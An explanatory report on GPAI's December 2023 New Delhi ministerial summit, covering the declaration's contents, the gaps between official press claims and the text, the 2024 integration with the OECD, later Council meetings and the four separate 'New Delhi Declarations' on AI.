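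In the chat on 13 December, Chandrasekhar, Camrose and Yoshida discussed governments' role in ensuring safe and trusted AI. The moderator was Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research AI and the only industry figure MeitY named. The organisers scheduled the chat for 10:00, in the middle of the panel on international regulation, so people interested in AI policy had to choose between the two.

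According to MeitY, the three men and their moderator discussed the complexity of computing and the need for heavy investment in research. They also discussed a "sandbox", a controlled environment for trying out new systems, which would depend on trust between those involved. They concluded that public trust would speed up progress. MeitY did not attribute these points to particular speakers, so it is unclear who proposed the sandbox, whether the others supported it, or whether it was meant to be national or international.

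Chandrasekhar also met separately with Barrot. They discussed the international governance of AI and reviewed the two countries' existing work on digital technology, according to France Alumni India. That work was based on a 2019 joint roadmap. It had gained momentum in July 2023, when Modi visited Paris and the two governments renewed a memorandum between MeitY and the French economy ministry. The French statement does not mention a new agreement from the December meeting.

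Barrot's trip was partly about business. He saw a demonstration at the authority that runs India's Aadhaar identity scheme and met French and Indian technology companies. France offered accelerator programmes and special visas to attract Indian start-ups and engineers. Barrot also held talks with other delegations, which the statement does not identify.

Chandrasekhar did most of the visible diplomacy. He appeared with the visiting ministers, met at least one of them privately and announced the declaration to the press, as Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*. Vaishnaw set out India's aims beforehand, and his rank as a Cabinet minister gave the opening more weight. It is not clear whether they agreed on this division in advance, but it fits their jobs, since Vaishnaw also had the railways to run, and Chandrasekhar had already spoken for India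 at Tokyo and attended Bletchley. The public accounts don't cover what either of them did behind closed doors to get the text agreed.

### The officials behind the ministers

S. Krishnan and Abhishek Singh did much of the remaining work. Krishnan joined Modi, the two ministers and Yoshida at the inauguration, according to Informatics. Singh was an additional secretary and headed the ministry's National e-Governance Division, which published the summit's agenda online.

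Singh had helped promote the summit abroad. According to the transcript of *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a speaker at the Internet Governance Forum in October told the audience that Singh would present the New Delhi meeting. In New Delhi, he and Krishnan were the two ministry officials on the jury for the AI Gamechangers Award.

Krishnan also gave a keynote on the last afternoon, at the session on the global AI divide. The other keynote speaker was Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament and chair of the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance. Tanzania did not belong to GPAI. Participants compared AI with the industrial revolution and looked to history for ways to make decisions more democratically this time. They argued that poorer regions needed skilled researchers and better infrastructure, and that AI developers would get authentic data only if they included the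 people it described.

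## What did the ministers agree, and what followed from it?

The Ministerial Council met in private on the afternoon of 13 December. It approved the declaration and a third Expert Support Centre, in Tokyo, and welcomed a plan for a small working group on GPAI's future. The working group had the largest effect. Less than seven months later, GPAI had combined with the OECD's work on AI.

### The closed meeting

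GPAI's agenda scheduled the Council meeting from 15:00 to 18:00, but it ran longer. Chandrasekhar told reporters it had taken four and a half hours, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a PTI report. Jain wrote of a four-hour discussion, and Business Today's *GPAI member countries unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration on AI* (2023) reported about five hours. If the meeting began on time, even four hours would have kept the ministers until 19:00, when the official dinner was due to start.

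No available source names the person who presided. Under GPAI's rules the Lead Chair ran the meetings, and Japan still held that role in December 2023. But the Cabinet Office of Japan recorded that Japan chaired the Council when it hosted the Tokyo summit, just before its own term as Lead Chair. India therefore probably presided in New Delhi, most likely through Chandrasekhar, who announced the results. A summary record would settle this, but the OECD's page of *GPAI Declarations* has none for this meeting.

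The declaration was also slow to appear. Jain could not get a copy after the briefing, and on 21 December Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023) still described the text as unpublished. Some journalists evidently had it sooner, since Business Today's article of 14 December repeats several of the declaration's paragraphs almost word for word. Business Today attributed the text to 28 countries and Chandrasekhar to 29, presumably because only he counted the EU.

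The Tokyo centre was the Council's most concrete decision, although the declaration does not mention it. Japan wanted the centre to support research in line with the G7's Hiroshima principles and to give policymakers evidence on generative AI. It opened on 1 July 2024 at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025).

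### Fourteen paragraphs

Much of GPAI's declaration restates what the members had already accepted. In paragraph 2 the ministers reiterated their commitment to the principles in the OECD Recommendation on AI. In paragraph 3 they promised to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" within their own jurisdictions, through regulations, policies, standards or other initiatives "as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" made it easy for everyone to agree, because the EU could count its AI Act and a government that preferred voluntary standards could count those.

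Paragraph 6 lists the risks that concerned the ministers:

- misinformation and disinformation
- unemployment
- lack of transparency and fairness
- weak protection of intellectual property and personal data
- threats to human rights and democratic values

The list does not include cyberattacks and terrorism, which Modi had warned about the day before, or the catastrophic risks of the most capable models, a central subject at Bletchley six weeks earlier. The ministers did call GPAI's role in dealing with generative AI "pivotal", but they meant its applied projects, not rules.

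India got its main proposal, "collaborative AI for global partnership", into paragraph 7, which lists computing power, diverse datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds as resources to share. But the ministers only supported India's "intention" to promote such sharing through projects, in compliance with laws on intellectual property and data protection. No member promised any computing time, data or money. Paragraph 8 expresses similarly general support for skills, infrastructure and risk management, including in low- and middle-income countries.

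In paragraph 9, the ministers made sustainable agriculture a new thematic priority. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, GPAI had four priorities after the Tokyo summit: climate change, health and life sciences, human rights, and a resilient society. Japan had proposed the last of these as host, so India was following its example. The ministers wanted AI to raise production, improve soil, help farmers cope with drought and floods, and benefit agricultural workers.

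In paragraph 13 the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to make it a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. Indian officials commonly use "nodal" for the body that coordinates a subject. In the same paragraph the ministers supported working further with other organisations, including the OECD, to "leverage synergies and avoid duplication of efforts". In paragraph 14 they committed GPAI to a more diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries".

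The declaration sets no deadlines and no binding duties, which GPAI's rules did not allow. The ministers could have set voluntary targets, such as a number of new members or a date for the first shared datasets, but did not. The declaration also omits the global framework that Modi wanted countries to complete within a time limit. Its closest provision is support for "governance mechanisms", which it does not suggest should be global.

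The Slovenian government welcomed a "commitment to appoint top experts" alongside the declaration. The declaration's 14 paragraphs contain praise for GPAI's experts and for their closer work with members, but no such commitment. Slovenia may have been referring to another decision of the Council or have read the text generously.

### What Chandrasekhar told the press

At his briefing that evening, Chandrasekhar made the declaration sound more ambitious. He said it promised to put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI, and that members would create applications "in healthcare, agriculture and many other areas". MeitY repeated this in its closing release, published in India Education Diary, as something the countries had agreed.

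The declaration does not refer to healthcare. Chandrasekhar had some basis for mentioning it, because health was already one of GPAI's priorities and Slovenia had raised it at a meeting the day before. But only agriculture was new, and the press reports gave the impression that the ministers had made a new commitment on both.

Chandrasekhar also said the members had agreed that GPAI would play a central role in AI governance and "lead the conversation about safe and trusted AI". Paragraph 13 of the declaration is weaker, presenting "a key role" for GPAI in global cooperation on innovation and governance only as something to work towards. PTI went further, reporting that the declaration affirmed a commitment to "drive a global governance framework", which no sentence in the text supports.

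Jain reported three further points from the briefing, the first being that Senegal had joined GPAI's Steering Committee. This would have given the only African member a part in preparing the work plan. It is not clear whether Senegal took up the seat or, if so, for how long. A footnote in *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), a GPAI concept note from June of that year, lists only five governments on the committee: India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules provided for six, so the missing one may well be Senegal.

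The other two points were that a task force or "smaller grouping" would spend the following months on the principles and guardrails needed to regulate AI, and that GPAI might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. A small group and a mid-term meeting did follow, but both dealt with GPAI's structure. It seems more likely that someone confused the two subjects, either at the briefing or in the report of it, than that the members planned a second group on guardrails and dropped it.

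### A secretariat about to lose its home

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to the concept note, GPAI's members tried that year to negotiate a replacement but failed. They supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and at the New Delhi summit the Executive Council and the Ministerial Council welcomed the chair's proposal for a working group on what should come next. The ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's independent identity less than three weeks before the original agreement was due to end, but the declaration contains nothing about the hosting problem.

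Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister, was more candid at the press conference. He said the Council had discussed GPAI's future and members would consider over the next few months how to "pool some of our expert resources with that of the OECD". In his remarks, published on France Alumni India, he presented this as a way to extend GPAI's reach and did not mention the failed negotiations. He also wanted GPAI to be open to new partners, provided they shared its members' "attachment to democracy".

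Slovenia had other priorities for GPAI. It asked for more projects on the problems of the Global South and help for countries without digital infrastructure, and it wanted GPAI to concentrate on its core mission of putting the OECD's principles into practice. These goals didn't require GPAI to join the OECD, but they would have been difficult to achieve without a functioning secretariat.

Eighteen members initially joined the working group, which met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council two options:

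1. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD.
2. GPAI and the OECD could create a joint partnership under GPAI's name.

The Executive Council chose the joint partnership the same day and spent the next three months on the details. It approved the final plan on 26 June and sent it to the ministers. The plan would pass if none of them commented by 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired.

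### The July 2024 agreement

The ministers met again at Bharat Mandapam on 3 July 2024, some of them online. Jitin Prasada, who now held Chandrasekhar's post at MeitY, chaired the meeting. The members had settled nearly everything beforehand, since the declaration announced the partnership that the Executive Council had approved a week earlier. The Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) nevertheless credits the consensus on GPAI's future to "extensive discussions and deliberations" at the meeting.

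The integrated partnership had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside it, plus the EU. It kept the GPAI name and the three Expert Support Centres. A new Plenary of all members became the main decision-making body, with ministers meeting above it as the Council. GPAI's experts and those of the OECD's own network, ONE AI, merged into one community.

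Official descriptions of the change vary. The OECD's *GPAI and OECD unite to advance coordinated international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) describes the two organisations as "joining forces", while the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) states that GPAI "has merged with" the OECD. Slovenia's wording is closer to what happened to the secretariat and the experts, though GPAI kept its own council.

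Sixteen countries joined GPAI through this agreement, thirteen of them European and the others Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Membership grew by more than half, but no African or Asian country joined, which is surprising given the promise in paragraph 14. For countries outside the OECD, the agreement did lower the annual fee, which was set to start at €20,000, compared with €54,000 before.

### Belgrade, Tokyo and New Delhi again

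Serbia hosted the next summit at the Palace of Serbia in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024 (Government of Serbia, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit*). It was the first Council meeting of the enlarged partnership. In the *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (GPAI, 2024), the ministers reaffirmed democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their shared values.

GPAI's *Council Record Summary* (2024), the published record of this meeting, gives details that are missing for December 2023. It names the chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, and the head of each delegation. It also records a disagreement over adding a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the July declaration had endorsed. The members were "not fully aligned" on the addition, and Begović left it out. All the delegations supported the final text, although one needed more time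 for approval at home. The New Delhi meeting may have had similar disagreements, even though its outcome was described as unanimous.

In May 2025 the new Tokyo centre held a workshop with more than 170 participants from 41 countries. Their proposals included laboratories to demonstrate socially useful AI and a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages. GPAI's Plenary heard the results in June.

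According to the Belgrade record, the Slovak Republic was to host the next Council in Bratislava at the end of 2025, but the OECD's list of declarations has no entry for such a meeting. The next documented Council took place in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea co-chaired it, according to GPAI's *Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The members' priorities included a reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct, analysis of AI agents, a toolkit for policymakers, and agriculture, which India had made a GPAI theme a little over two years earlier.

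Malta and Saudi Arabia joined that month, raising the total to 46 countries, though IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) still gave the earlier figure of 44. Both newcomers are high-income countries, so their joining did little to advance the promised focus on poorer ones. Saudi Arabia is also an absolute monarchy, which is hard to reconcile with the attachment to democracy that Barrot had wanted from new partners. According to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants now have to commit to the values of the OECD Recommendation and show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The page lists 46 countries and the EU, with no later additions, and an expert community of over 500 people.

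### Did GPAI stay independent?

The ministers evidently saw a need to connect the merger with their earlier promise. In the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (2024), they recalled their dedication to GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and, three paragraphs later, announced the partnership with the OECD.

The 2023 declaration and the later arrangement with the OECD are arguably consistent. The declaration supported closer work with the OECD and less duplication. GPAI had never been fully separate from the OECD, since it had taken its principles from there and had its secretariat there from the start. The new arrangement kept GPAI's name and gave all members an equal vote, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. Serbia and Singapore, which are not OECD members, have since co-chaired GPAI. The partnership now works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Previously, two-thirds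 of the members could outvote the rest on most matters.

But the concept note also places GPAI under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. GPAI's members approve their own budget, but it forms part of the OECD's budget, which India and the five other GPAI members outside the OECD take no part in adopting. The secretariat belongs to the OECD, and GPAI's reports carry both organisations' logos and appear on a site hosted by the OECD.

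The experts also lost some independence. They used to be solely responsible for their reports, but the Plenary now has to approve anything published as GPAI's work. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme once members have had three weeks to comment, but these projects use a related brand and get no money from the partnership's budget.

The second reading is stronger. "Identity" can mean little more than a name and a distinct membership, and GPAI kept both. Independence is much harder to claim when another organisation supplies the staff, procedures and financial rules. The members also had the option of a secretariat outside the OECD in March 2024 and turned it down. They chose efficiency over independence, which may have been right given the cost and the approaching deadline.

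### Four declarations named after New Delhi

Between September 2023 and February 2026, governments adopted four texts on AI, or partly on AI, that people call the New Delhi Declaration.

| Date | Adopted by | Subject | Did China take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | G20 leaders | The world economy and development, with a passage on AI | Yes |
| 13 December 2023 | GPAI's 29 members | Principles, risks and GPAI's priorities | No |
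| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI's members | The integrated partnership with the OECD | No |
| February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at the AI Impact Summit | Access to AI, its use in health care and education, and ethical safeguards | Yes |

The two GPAI texts are the easiest to confuse. Only the July 2024 text has "New Delhi" in its official title, and the ministers in Belgrade meant that text when they referred to the "New Delhi GPAI Declaration".

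The 2026 New Delhi Declaration came from India's AI Impact Summit, not from GPAI, although GPAI's Council met in the city during the summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that both the United States and China endorsed it. It is not binding either, and Nolan found that it gave little detail on how governments would put it into practice.
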